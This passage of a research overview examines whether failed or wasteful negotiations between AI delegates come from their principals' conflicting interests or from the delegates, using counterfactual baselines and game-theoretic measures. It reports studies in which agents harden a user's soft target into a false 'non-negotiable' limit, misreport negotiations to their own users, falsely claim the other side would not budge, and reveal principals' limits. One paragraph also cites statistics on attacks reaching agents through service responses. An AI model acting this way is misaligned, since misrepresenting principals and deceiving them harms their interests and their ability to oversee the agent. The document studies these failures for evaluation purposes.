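# Counterfactual baselines for separating inherited conflict from conflict created by AI delegates

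## The question: did the principals or their delegates cause the bad outcome?

AI agents that act for different people increasingly deal with one another, as when a retailer's agent bargains with a supplier's. The person or organisation an AI agent acts for is its *principal*, and the agent is that principal's *delegate*. Some of these dealings end badly, either with no agreement or with one that wastes much of what both sides could have had. This may happen because the principals' interests clash, or because the delegates represent their principals wrongly or deal clumsily with each other. To help separate these causes, an evaluator compares the delegates' result with a *counterfactual baseline*, which is the outcome that would have occurred with the same principals but different actors.

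Delegation of this kind already happens. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and consulted nobody once trading began.

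### Two failed sales

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sale of a used bicycle as a simple negotiation game. At a price of P dollars, the seller gains P − 650 and the buyer gains 750 − P. Without a sale, both gain nothing. This pair of zeros is the *disagreement point*, which is what each principal gets without an agreement. The *joint surplus* is the principals' total gain over the disagreement point. Here it is (P − 650) + (750 − P) = 100 at any price, so the price only determines how the buyer and seller split the $100. Any price strictly between $650 and $750 leaves both better off.

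Suppose two assistants trade offers for a dozen turns and then give up, and their owners miss out on a combined $100. The owners might well have secured that money by talking to each other. This alternative is called *direct play*, in which the same principals handle the same situation without delegates.

If the seller's minimum rises to $760 and the buyer's maximum stays at $750, the joint surplus of a sale becomes −$10, and every price leaves at least one owner worse off than walking away. Two assistants that give up after a dozen turns have then done the right thing. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, counts any agreement in such an episode as a failure. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) presents a similar benchmark in which 10% of the scenarios allow no acceptable deal. A failure to agree is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that anything went wrong.

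A completed deal is also weak evidence that things went right. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents negotiated over several issues at once and reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in about six turns on average. Yet the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. Both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but 76.6% of the deals did not include it.

A delegate can also cost its own principal money without reducing the joint surplus. In one of Anthropic's trial markets, the smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sold a broken folding bike for $38. In another, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The lower price left the seller $27 worse off and the buyer $27 better off, so an evaluator who looks only at the joint surplus will miss the seller's loss.

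### Miscoordination and conflict

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used vocabulary for such failures and sorts them by the agents' objectives. *Miscoordination* occurs when agents that want the same outcome fail to bring it about. If two agents both want a prize that only one can win, their conflict is not miscoordination, because each wants to win it and their preferences are therefore symmetric but not identical.

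Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull left. Although neither model had the goal of blocking the vehicle, together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

*Conflict*, in their usage, is broader than a fight. It covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier in a mixed-motive setting. A setting is mixed-motive when the agents' objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed, and an outcome is on the Pareto frontier when no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. (A third category, collusion, concerns cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, and it matters less here.)

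If each assistant has adopted its owner's preferences, the definition classifies the two failed bicycle sales correctly. The sale with limits of $650 and $750 is conflict, because a price of $700 would have pleased both sides. The sale with limits of $760 and $750 is not, because every price would have hurt at least one side. The definition therefore identifies whether the agents missed a deal that would have benefited both sides, but not whether the problem began with the principals or the agents. This is because both of its terms depend on whether the *agents'* objectives agree, and an agent's objective may differ from its principal's. Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave the alignment of a single agent outside their scope, but they note that agents aligned with different actors can still end up in conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

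*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a clear example of this gap. Two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6 points, and a beachfront road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The motorway scores higher whether the other car takes it (3 against 2) or not (6 against 0), so both cars take it and score 3 each. Tossing a coin to decide which car takes the motorway would have given each an average of 4, so this is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense.

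The passengers may not be in conflict even if their cars are. One passenger may prefer the scenic road, a possibility that Sourbut and colleagues raise. The two people would then happily have taken different roads, and only the cars are competing for the motorway. If both passengers want the motorway as much as their cars do, the cars have inherited a real conflict. The cars' scores and the traffic jam are the same in both cases.

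Delegates can also cooperate with each other and still harm a principal. Two delegates that share the sole objective of closing a deal may sell the bicycle with the $760 minimum for $700, which leaves the seller $60 worse off than if she had kept it.

### Inherited loss and delegation loss

The evaluator needs to divide the shortfall by origin. *Inherited loss* is the part that the principals' own preferences and situation would produce without delegates. *Delegation loss* is the further shortfall that appears when delegates act for them. Delegation loss is negative when delegation brings a gain. For example, if two assistants settle on $700 where their owners would both have bluffed and walked away, delegation has added $100.

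That last possibility matters for the first bicycle sale, because overlapping limits alone do not show that the assistants caused the loss. People who hide their limits from each other also miss good deals. If the two owners would have failed to agree when haggling themselves, the $100 loss was inherited, even though a price existed that suited both. The principals' situation includes what they want, what they know about each other, and how long they can hold out.

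With limits of $760 and $750, the principals would normally fail to agree on a sale even if they negotiated directly. Nobody has lost anything compared with the outcomes that were available. There is a loss relative to a hoped-for sale, but all of it is inherited from the principals. The size of a loss always depends on the reference point, so an evaluator has to state that point before dividing the loss between principals and delegates.

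### Why the transcript does not settle it

The log of a failed negotiation may not show whether the principals or their delegates caused the failure. Suppose the seller's assistant writes that its client cannot go below $760, the buyer's assistant offers $750, and the talks end. Two different sellers could be behind these same messages. One really does need $760, so her assistant was faithful and no deal was possible. The other hoped for $760 but would have taken $650, so her assistant turned a hope into a limit and may have cost her and the buyer a combined $100.

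Pan and colleagues observed agents doing what the second assistant did. In one run, a user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum" and warned the agent against making up a tougher limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Across 11,200 runs with eight models, agents hardened preferences in this way in 2.92% of negotiations when they had only a written description of the user, and in 17.35% when a user took part in the conversation. It seems well established that agents do this, but the exact rates may not carry over to real people, because a language model simulated the users and another model judged the transcripts.

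They could detect it because they also had the private messages between user and agent. A fuller log helps, but finding a misrepresentation in it doesn't establish that the delegate caused the result. The seller who would have taken $650 might, on her own, have opened at $760, called it her final offer and lost the same buyer. The fuller log would then contain the delegate's misstatement of her position, even though direct play would have ended the same way. Hardening was only weakly related to payouts in these experiments (a median correlation of 0.08 within models).

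Asking the principals afterwards is not a safe substitute, because much of what they know comes from their delegates. Pan and colleagues found that agents misreported the negotiation to their own users in about 13% of the runs that included a user. One agent pressed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. In Anthropic's markets, participants gave almost the same fairness ratings to deals made by the weaker and stronger models (4.06 and 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed), although the weaker model got them worse prices.

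The type of failure also doesn't show whether the principals or their delegates caused it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents buy from a shared stock of resources for private projects. If their combined orders exceeded the stock, both agents got nothing for that round. The experimenters set in advance how far the agents' goals conflicted. Excess orders ruined 24.7% of rounds when the goals conflicted strongly and 6.9% when they were fully compatible. Conflicting goals make this failure more common, but a single ruined round doesn't show whether the goals conflicted, and even under strong conflict better joint plans were available. These agents had no principals, so the experiment covers bad dealings between agents but not misrepresentation of a principal.

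Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a judge labelling a finished transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks reached the agent through an online service's response, but 84.6% of all the classified test cases used that route, so its high share among successes is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to it. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show an effect in either direction.

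Their subject is the history of a single agent, but the same reasoning applies to delegates. Counting invented limits in failed negotiations tells us little unless someone also counts them in successful ones. Rerunning the same negotiation without the invented limit is a better test.

### What depends on the answer

The two kinds of loss need different fixes. If a seller needs $760 and a buyer has $750, better delegates still can't find a price that suits both. The owners could change the terms, bring in a mediator to look for something else worth trading, or go without a deal. Pushing the delegates to agree more often would do harm here. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that where no gains from trade exist, the rate of deals is the rate at which agents violate somebody's limit.

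Mediation between the principals is just as useless against a delegate that misreports them. If the owners would have agreed at $700, they have no conflict to mediate, but a mediator who hears from the seller's assistant that $760 is the minimum will wrongly conclude that they do. A different model, clearer instructions or a check with the principal before the delegate commits to anything might help, though these repairs are not necessarily easy. Liu tested 17 open-weight models and found that 48% of their agreements breached at least one duty to the principal, for instance by revealing the principal's limit to the other side. On the one model that Liu tried to repair, neither better prompting nor a guard written in code made much difference.

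To decide which repair to try, an evaluator needs to estimate what would have happened without the delegates. Researchers use two kinds of baseline. The first is direct play. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, compare agents that follow people's written instructions with people who negotiate in the same setting. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares humans and language models in the same bargaining game. The second is an ideal bargain, which the evaluator computes from the principals' preferences and circumstances. Liang and Xu, for example, measure agents against the theoretical equilibrium of a bargaining model. An ideal bargain may leave out the principals' own stubbornness and mistakes, which direct play reflects, so an evaluator who relies on an ideal bargain alone may blame the delegates for failures that the principals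 would have produced themselves.

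## Dividing a shortfall into inherited and delegation losses

An evaluator can compare direct play, an ideal bargain and the delegates' result by measuring the principals' average welfare under each. Average welfare is the sum of the principals' utilities divided by the number of principals, where a principal's *utility* is a number that is higher the more that principal prefers the outcome. The delegates may pursue other goals, but how well they achieve them does not count toward average welfare. Each loss is the difference in average welfare between two of the three outcomes.

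### Five levels of welfare

The highest level is the *ideal welfare*, the average if every principal could have their favourite outcome at the same time. In the first bicycle sale, the seller would like a price of $750 and the buyer a price of $650, and each would gain $100 at their preferred price. They can't both get their price, and any actual sale gives them an average gain of $50. This is the *best feasible welfare*, the highest average any possible outcome can give. The $50 difference comes from the principals' conflicting wishes. No delegate could recover it, and few people would call it a failure.

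The third level is the *Nash equilibrium* of the principals' own game, where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Welfare is often lower there than at the best feasible outcome, because each person pursues their own interest and no binding agreement stops them. The fourth level is direct play, which can fall below the equilibrium because people make mistakes, or above it because they trust each other and take turns. The fifth level is the delegates' result.

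The delegates' shortfall from the best feasible outcome then has two parts:

best feasible − delegates = (best feasible − direct play) + (direct play − delegates)

The first bracket is the inherited loss and the second is the delegation loss. This split is arithmetic and holds for any value of direct play, but that value is hard to find. An evaluator who has never seen the principals handle the situation themselves may use the equilibrium instead, which can change the conclusion.

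Economists and computer scientists summarise the drop from the second level to the third as the *price of anarchy*, which compares the best feasible welfare with the welfare in the worst equilibrium. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) applies it to auctions among AI agents in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. By a known theorem, every equilibrium of such an auction for a single item achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, of the best possible welfare. If bidding agents lose 50% of the possible welfare on average, equilibrium play can't explain the loss. It might explain a 30% loss, but the theorem covers the worst case and doesn't estimate the loss in a particular auction. When all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, the equilibrium loses no welfare, so even a 30% loss needs another explanation.

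### The route game

The route game of Sourbut and colleagues is small enough to work through completely. Route A is the motorway and route B is the beachfront. Two cars on A score 3 each, two cars on B score 0 each, and cars on different routes score 6 and 2. We assume for now that the passengers have the same payoffs as their cars.

The ideal welfare is 6, because each passenger would most like to have the motorway to themselves. The best feasible welfare is 4, the average of 6 and 2. In equilibrium, both cars take A and welfare is 3. The table shows the delegation loss for three ways the cars might behave, first for passengers who would both have taken A and then for passengers who would have taken turns on the motorway.

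| What the cars do | Average welfare | Delegation loss if the passengers would have reached 3 | Delegation loss if the passengers would have reached 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take A | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Both take B | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Take turns on A | 4 | −1 (a gain) | 0 |

The top row matters most for the choice of baseline. The cars in it pursue their passengers' goals and respond sensibly to each other, but each passenger still ends up 1 point short. That shortfall is inherited if the baseline is the equilibrium, but the cars caused it if the baseline is passengers who would have taken turns.

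### Would people take turns?

An experiment with people suggests that both baselines can be right, depending on how often the same two people meet. In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had 24 pairs play a two-road game for at least 300 rounds. Its payoffs rank in the same order as the route game's. A player alone on the fast road earned 300 points, two players sharing it earned 0, a player alone on the side road lost 100, and two players sharing that road lost 200 each. The fast road is the better choice whatever the other player does, so both players earn 0 in equilibrium, but if they take turns they each average 100 points per round.

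In the first 50 rounds, the players' average payoffs clustered near 0. By rounds 250 to 300, many players were earning about 100 per round. Over the course of the game, 17 of the 24 pairs settled into taking turns, and the other seven never did.

Most players discovered the pattern by accident. Two players on different roads must first happen to swap in the same round. If one player switches roads in a fraction r₁ of rounds and the other in a fraction r₂, Helbing and colleagues calculate an average wait of 2/(r₁r₂) rounds. Two people who each switch once in ten rounds would wait about 200 rounds for their first simultaneous swap, and the pattern may not last after that. The experimenters had also told the players that everyone could average 100 points by varying their decisions, and this hint raised the rate of switching by 75%.

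In the route game, 3 is the more plausible level of direct play for two strangers who meet once. It could be 4 for two neighbours who drive the same roads every morning for a year, though Helbing and colleagues doubt that turn-taking would emerge in real traffic, where conditions keep changing.

The gain in the bottom row of the table is no more certain, because delegates only get it if they alternate in opposite roles. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) paired copies of small open-weight models for ten rounds of several two-player games. In one game, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B changed their action every round in 583 of 600 pairings. But in 88.2% of these pairs, both copies made the same choice as each other each round. Two cars that behaved this way would meet on A one day and on B the next, and would average 1.5 points, half of what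 they would get by staying on A. GPT-4 also failed to take turns in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), where it stuck to its preferred option in a repeated game in which people tend to alternate.

Stronger models can do better even in a single round. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model choose simultaneously without communicating, and told each copy that the other players ran the same model. They scored 13 models on a scale where −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is the worst equilibrium in which all players follow the same strategy, and +1 is the best outcome. Two cars on route A would score 0, two cars on route B would score −1, and cars on different routes would score +1. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium in nearly all the two-player games, but several open-weight models scored below −0.5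 in games that reward players for choosing differently. The scale has no level for direct play by people, so a negative score doesn't show that people would have done better.

### A comparison that includes human play

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measured the last two levels in one game. In each round, 20 commuters choose between two identical roads, and a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on that road. The ideal level is 24 minutes, the time for someone alone on a road. The best feasible average is 60 minutes, with ten commuters on each road. This split is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would need 64 minutes.

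Twelve groups of paid participants had an average travel time of about 62 minutes. Groups of agents running GPT-5.4 mini averaged 73 minutes when a daily message listed the previous day's travel times, and 96 minutes when the message named the emptier road but warned that many drivers might switch to it. People who received either message stayed close to 62 minutes. The inherited loss is about 2 minutes, and the delegation loss is about 11 minutes with the first message and 34 with the second.

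Conflicting interests can't explain the 34 minutes. In a version with 50 agents, nearly all of them crowded onto one road after the warning. With 47 on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from about 95 minutes to 26 by being the only one to switch.

These numbers are more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of how much delegation worsens outcomes in general. The agents did not act for the participants, Ezaki and colleagues ran the two parts of the study at different times, and the people had a cash incentive that the agents lacked. The result also varies with the model. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before choosing, the average under the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. Agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default setting crowded onto one road even without the warning.

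An average can also hide who bears the loss. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the mean trip took 71 minutes, but the agents averaged 80 and the people 44. If each agent had been driving for a client, those clients would have done much worse than the average.

### Four properties of delegates

We can't tell from a delegation loss of 34 minutes what is wrong with the delegates. Sourbut and colleagues offer a theory of the possible faults, in which delegation is two games with the same moves. The *agent game* lists what each combination of moves is worth to the delegates, and the *principal game* lists what it is worth to the principals. Four measures, each from 0 to 1, describe the delegates.

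*Individual alignment* (IA) is how closely a delegate's preferences match those of its own principal. Doubling all of a person's utilities, or adding 10 to each, leaves the person's preferences unchanged, so the two sets of utilities need a common form before anyone can compare them. Sourbut and colleagues subtract a central value from each set and divide by the magnitude m of what remains. In their experiments, the central value is the average over all outcomes and m is the ordinary length of a vector. If v is the delegate's standardised utility and v̂ the principal's, then

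IA = 1 − ½ m(v̂ − v)

Identical preferences give 1 and exactly opposite preferences give 0.

In the original version of the route game, the passengers' payoffs differ from those of their cars:

| First car, second car | Payoffs of the cars | Payoffs of the passengers |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| A, B | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| B, A | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| B, B | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

With a simpler choice of m (the largest single entry), the first car has an individual alignment of 1/3 and the second 5/6. Both cars still take A, and the passengers average 2.5. Both passengers would most like the first to take B and the second to take A. That outcome gives them an average of 5, so the ideal and the best feasible welfare are equal. Whatever the other does, B is at least as good as A for the first passenger, and A is at least as good as B for the second, so two people choosing for themselves would very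 probably have reached that outcome. The whole shortfall of 2.5 is therefore a delegation loss, although the cars behave exactly as they did when the loss was inherited.

The same payoffs show a danger in using an equilibrium to estimate how people would act. With the first passenger on A and the second on B, neither gains by switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 3. An evaluator who uses the worst equilibrium as the baseline will report a delegation loss of 0.5 when the loss is probably 2.5.

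*Individual capability* (IC) is how well a delegate pursues its own goals, given what the others do. It equals 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the gap between its worst and best available replies that the delegate fails to gain. An agent that stays on the crowded road when it has only one alternative has picked its worst reply, so its IC for that round is 0. The agents in the commuting experiment could therefore have had the right goal and failed by choosing badly.

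*Collective alignment* (CA) is how similar the delegates' preferences are to one another. The calculation compares each delegate with an imaginary one that cares only about the group's total:

CA = 1 − Σ wᵢ · m(g − vᵢ)

Here vᵢ is the standardised utility of delegate i, g is the group's standardised total utility, and wᵢ is delegate i's share of the summed magnitudes, so delegates with stronger preferences get more weight. The two cars have a collective alignment of 1/3. The same calculation gives 5/8 for the passengers, so they are more aligned with each other than their cars are.

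*Collective capability* (CC) is how far the delegates can work together to escape a bad equilibrium, whether by communicating, making commitments or following a norm. Let M be the best feasible welfare in the agent game, E the welfare in its worst equilibrium, and L the lowest welfare possible when each delegate's reply is within its own ε of its best. The delegates then achieve at least L + CC × (M − E). If the cars are individually competent, L equals E, so a CC of 0 guarantees them the worst equilibrium's welfare of 3 and a CC of 1 guarantees the best feasible welfare of 4.

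### How the four properties limit the loss

The main theorem of Sourbut and colleagues combines these measures into an upper limit on the principals' shortfall from their best feasible welfare:

shortfall ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(E − L) + (1 − CC)(M − E)] + R

The first term is the damage that misaligned delegates can do to the n principals. It grows with m̂ᵢ, the strength of principal i's preferences, because a principal with stronger preferences loses more when misrepresented. The constant K converts the overall distance between two sets of preferences into the largest difference on any single outcome.

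Inside the square brackets, E − L is the loss from poor individual play, and (1 − CC)(M − E) is the part of the gap between equilibrium welfare and the best feasible welfare that the delegates jointly fail to close. The factor r converts welfare from the delegates' scale to the principals' scale. R is a remainder that arises when the conversion rate differs between principal-delegate pairs. It is zero if all the rates are equal or if the delegates all have the same preferences.

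In the version of the route game where cars and passengers share the same payoffs, the first term and R are both 0 and r is 1. For two competent cars that both take A, with a CC of 0, the limit is (3 − 3) + (4 − 3) = 1, which equals their shortfall. If both take B, each has chosen its worst reply and L falls to 0, so the limit becomes (3 − 0) + (4 − 3) = 4, which again equals the shortfall. In most games the limit is larger than the shortfall, so each term is an upper bound on the damage from its source rather than a measure of it.

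The theorem uses the best feasible outcome as its reference point and does not include direct play. If two cars lose a point because both take A, that point counts as missing collective capability even if the passengers would have made the same choice. Collective capability can therefore be low when delegation loss is zero, so an evaluator still needs to know what the principals would have achieved through direct play.

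### Why faithful delegates can still do badly

Sourbut and colleagues prove that delegates with the right goals and good judgement can still fall short of the best feasible outcome. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose two principals get 0.95 each if both cooperate and 0.05 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player 0. Two perfectly aligned and individually capable delegates will both defect if they can't make a deal, so each principal loses 0.9 of the best feasible 0.95. With other payoffs, the loss can be as close as we like to 100% of the whole payoff range. If the principals would have defected against each other anyway, the loss is inherited, and aligning each delegate better with its principal would not reduce it.

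Similar preferences do not prevent a large shortfall either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two people each name a claim, both receive roughly the lower one, and whoever claimed less gets a small bonus. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so in the only equilibrium both name the lowest possible claim. As the number of possible claims grows, the bonus becomes trivial compared with the stakes and collective alignment approaches 1, but the equilibrium still wastes almost all of the available payoff.

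Small errors can cause equally large losses. Sourbut and colleagues construct games whose only equilibrium gives everyone their ideal outcome, but in which delegates that play slightly worse than their best replies may end up close to the worst outcome. This can happen because a delegate's best reply to a mistaken partner may itself be poor. Small errors do less damage in many games, but an evaluator can't infer from small individual mistakes that the losses are small.

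If the delegates score 1 on individual alignment and on both kinds of capability, the principals' outcome is on their Pareto frontier. But it need not have the highest average welfare, because the delegates may weigh the principals differently from the evaluator. Suppose one outcome gives Ann 1 point and Ben 0, while another gives Ann 0 and Ben 2. The evaluator prefers the second. If Ann's delegate counts each of her points as 3 and Ben's delegate counts each of his as 1, the delegates' total is 3 for the first outcome and 2 for the second, so they choose the first. Each delegate still has its principal's preferences, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by 3 doesn't change what the person prefers.

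Average welfare falls by half a point here, but this is a fault in the delegates only if the evaluator's weights are right. Equal weights may be easy to defend for money, but they are harder to justify for comfort, time or scenery. Bargaining solutions weigh the parties by other rules. An evaluator should choose the weights before looking at the results, because different weights can turn a loss into a gain.

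### Simulations and estimates

Sourbut and colleagues also tested the theory on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time while holding the other three at 0.9. At each step, they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each and recorded the principals' average welfare. Welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, which they attribute to coordination being easier when there are few outcomes. The general pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes and for other values of the fixed measures, although the theorem's limit became looser in larger games. They considered only strategies without randomisation, because no existing method could find all the relevant equilibria otherwise. Random payoffs are also a poor model of a negotiation, so the relative importance of alignment may not carry over to real negotiations.

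The measures are harder to estimate from observed behaviour than to define. Alignment is easier to estimate than capability, because an evaluator who knows what a sample of outcomes was worth to both principal and delegate can compare the two sets of numbers directly. To judge capability, the evaluator must compare what the delegates achieved with what they could have achieved, but delegates of fixed ability may never produce the better or worse alternatives. The evaluator must also observe the delegates both alone and as a group to learn their individual skill and their ability to cooperate.

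Sourbut and colleagues therefore assume that the evaluator sees the delegates act both alone and together, and that no payoff is negative. Even then, they obtain only upper limits. For collective capability, the limit is the lowest welfare observed in joint play divided by the highest. If two competent cars sometimes average 3 and sometimes 4, the limit is 3/4, although their true collective capability may be 0. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, alignment estimates were far more accurate than capability estimates. Logs of real negotiations mostly record delegates acting together, so they are weak evidence about capability, and an evaluator will usually need experiments that isolate one cause at a time.

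### Limits of the model

In the model, each principal has exactly one delegate. This excludes a couple who share one assistant, and a firm whose purchasing and legal agents both take part in the same deal. The delegates also choose only once, without seeing the others' choices. The theory has no separate account of how trust, learning or retaliation develops over time, though a year of commuting could be described as one large game in which each move is a plan for the whole year.

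A more serious limit on separating the two losses is that the principal game gives the principals no moves of their own. It lists only what the delegates' moves are worth to them. Treating its equilibrium as direct play assumes that people would have the same moves as their delegates and that they would play them as the equilibrium predicts. The experiment of Helbing and colleagues casts doubt on the second assumption once people meet often enough. The first can fail just as easily. Two passengers who know each other might phone before setting off or agree to share one car, but the game allows only moves A and B.

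## Deciding what to hold fixed about the principals

To compare delegates with direct play, an evaluator keeps the principals the same and changes who acts for them. Keeping the principals the same can mean fixing their utilities, the instructions they write, or the text their delegates receive. This choice can determine whether a failed deal counts as the delegate's fault or the principal's.

### Utilities, instructions and text

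In the first bicycle sale, the seller's utility at each price is her gain over her $650 minimum. Her instruction is what she tells her assistant, such as "I'm hoping for $760". The text is everything the model receives, which usually includes wording the app's developer added to her instruction.

Suppose the owners would have agreed on a price in person, but the seller's assistant refused anything below $760 and the sale fell through. The table shows who caused the $100 loss, depending on where the limit came from and what the evaluator holds fixed.

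| Where the $760 limit came from | Utilities fixed | Instructions fixed | Text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller wrote "nothing below $760", though she would have taken $650 | Delegate | Principal | Principal |
| The app changed "hoping for $760" to "minimum price $760" | Delegate | Delegate | Principal |
| The model received her true limit and made up a higher one | Delegate | Delegate | Delegate |

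A benchmark that gives every model the same written scenario fixes the text. This compares models fairly, but in the middle row the seller is blamed for a sentence she never wrote. Fixing the utilities avoids this. It is also the only choice that allows comparison with direct play, because people who act for themselves don't write instructions. But "delegate" then covers everything between the seller's wishes and the final offer, including her own careless wording.

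### Inducing values with money

Utilities are hard to hold fixed because nobody can observe them. Experimental economists get around this by paying participants according to a known schedule, which gives participants the preferences the experimenter wants. Smith (1976) called these *induced values* in *Experimental economics*, and Smith (1980) restated the theory as three precepts in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*.

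An experimenter could simulate the bicycle sale with two people and without a bicycle. She privately promises the "seller" the agreed price minus $650, and the "buyer" $750 minus the agreed price. If they don't agree, neither gets anything. Smith's first precept, *nonsatiation*, holds that a person with a costless choice between more money and less will take more. If so, the seller wants a high price and the buyer a low one, regardless of what they think of bicycles.

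The experimenter doesn't need to know how much either of them values a dollar. Suppose she pays a buyer $10 for the first unit of some good, $7 for the second and $4 for the third, and the market price is $6. The buyer's profit is $4 from one unit, $5 from two and $3 from three, so anyone who prefers more money buys two. In general, if she pays R(q) for q units and the price is p, the buyer picks the q that maximises U(R(q) − pq), where U is the buyer's unknown utility of money. At the maximum,

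U′ × (R′(q) − p) = 0

Since U′ is positive, R′(q) must equal p. This condition doesn't depend on the unknown U, so the experimenter can work out how much the buyer will want at every price.

This is convenient for research on delegates because the experimenter can give the same schedule to many pairs of people and to agents running on several models, and can calculate the best feasible welfare in advance. Experiments in which people and language models trade chips of assigned value use this method.

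We can ignore the unknown U only when the buyer knows the outcome of each choice, which is rare in bargaining. A seller with an offer of $690 can take a sure gain of $40 or hold out for an even chance of selling at $740, for an average gain of $45. A cautious person would take the $40. We can't tell from the payment schedule whether this is a mistake, but an evaluator who compares average gains will record it as one.

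### What induced values leave out

Smith's second precept, *complexity*, is that people care about more than the payment. They may dislike the effort of trading, enjoy the outcome for its own sake, or mind how much others earn. Experimenters limit these influences by making the rewards large compared with the effort, paying a small commission on each trade (5 cents in two markets Smith describes), and keeping each person's payoffs private so that nobody can compare them.

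Some of these influences are central to delegation, since saving effort is a main reason to delegate. Someone who gives up a $5 deal to avoid an hour of haggling has lost $5 by the payment schedule but may be better off. An agent that closes the deal for them adds $5 by the schedule, but the hour it saves them is probably worth more.

Private payoffs also remove most concern for fairness. Outside the laboratory, a man might sell his bicycle to a student for $660 because he wants her to be able to afford it. If his assistant gets $740 from her, he is $80 better off on the schedule but worse off by his own standards. Anonymous participants who never meet again also have no relationship or reputation to protect. An experimenter can restore some of this by pairing the same two people for many rounds, as Helbing and colleagues did in their road game. A bad reputation can then cost a participant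 money, but only with that partner.

Smith's third precept, *parallelism*, is that laboratory results apply elsewhere under similar conditions. He thought that critics who call an experiment unrealistic should bring field data showing a difference, and that economists should then add the missing factor to the theory. This seems reasonable for anonymous markets, but it is less reassuring for delegates, because the missing factors may be the ones they handle badly. An agent that gains an extra $20 by insulting the buyer would do well in any one-off experiment with induced values. The evaluator should therefore report losses measured this way as losses of money.

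Payment gives a human participant a reason to want a high price, but an AI delegate only receives a description of the schedule. Smith notes that people can act as if imaginary profits were real, but that the results then depend more on the experimenter, the participants and the difficulty of the task. For an AI delegate the profits are always imaginary, so it matters who writes the description. The experiment tests only the delegate if the experimenter copies the schedule into the prompt, but if paid participants write their own instructions, the results also reflect whatever they fail to put into words.

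### Real preferences and written personas

Researchers can instead ask people about things they really own or want, as Anthropic did when its employees' belongings were for sale. This brings back fairness, sentiment and concern for the other person. But people may not report their preferences truthfully. A seller who suspects the buyer will see her answer has a reason to say $760 even if she would accept less.

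Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964) devised a procedure that removes this incentive. The seller names her minimum, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is at or above her minimum, she sells at that price, and otherwise she keeps the bicycle. Suppose she values it at $650. If she says $760 and the draw is $700, she misses a gain of $50. If she says $600 and the draw is $620, she has to sell at a loss of $30. She therefore does best by naming her true minimum. The procedure works well for a single price, but it is much harder to use for a deal that also involves delivery dates, guarantees and goodwill. Most evaluators will have to rely on interviews, and short interviews miss part of what people want.

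The delegation loss includes measurement errors of this kind. If the seller's true minimum is $690 but the evaluator has recorded $650, an assistant that rightly turns down $680 will appear to have lost her $30.

The easiest option is a *persona*, a written description that stands in for a person, like the simulated users of Pan and colleagues. A persona is the same in every run, but nobody gains or loses from the outcome, and there is no person who could play directly. Another model has to play the part to provide the baseline, so the evaluator is comparing two models. The wording of a persona is also imprecise. An agent told to be patient, as in Liang and Xu's supply contracts, may act more or less patiently than the evaluator assumes.

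Induced values therefore seem best for measuring the size of a loss. Real preferences are better for testing whether a result matters to anyone, and personas are most useful for trying out a design before paying participants.

### What people ask of a delegate

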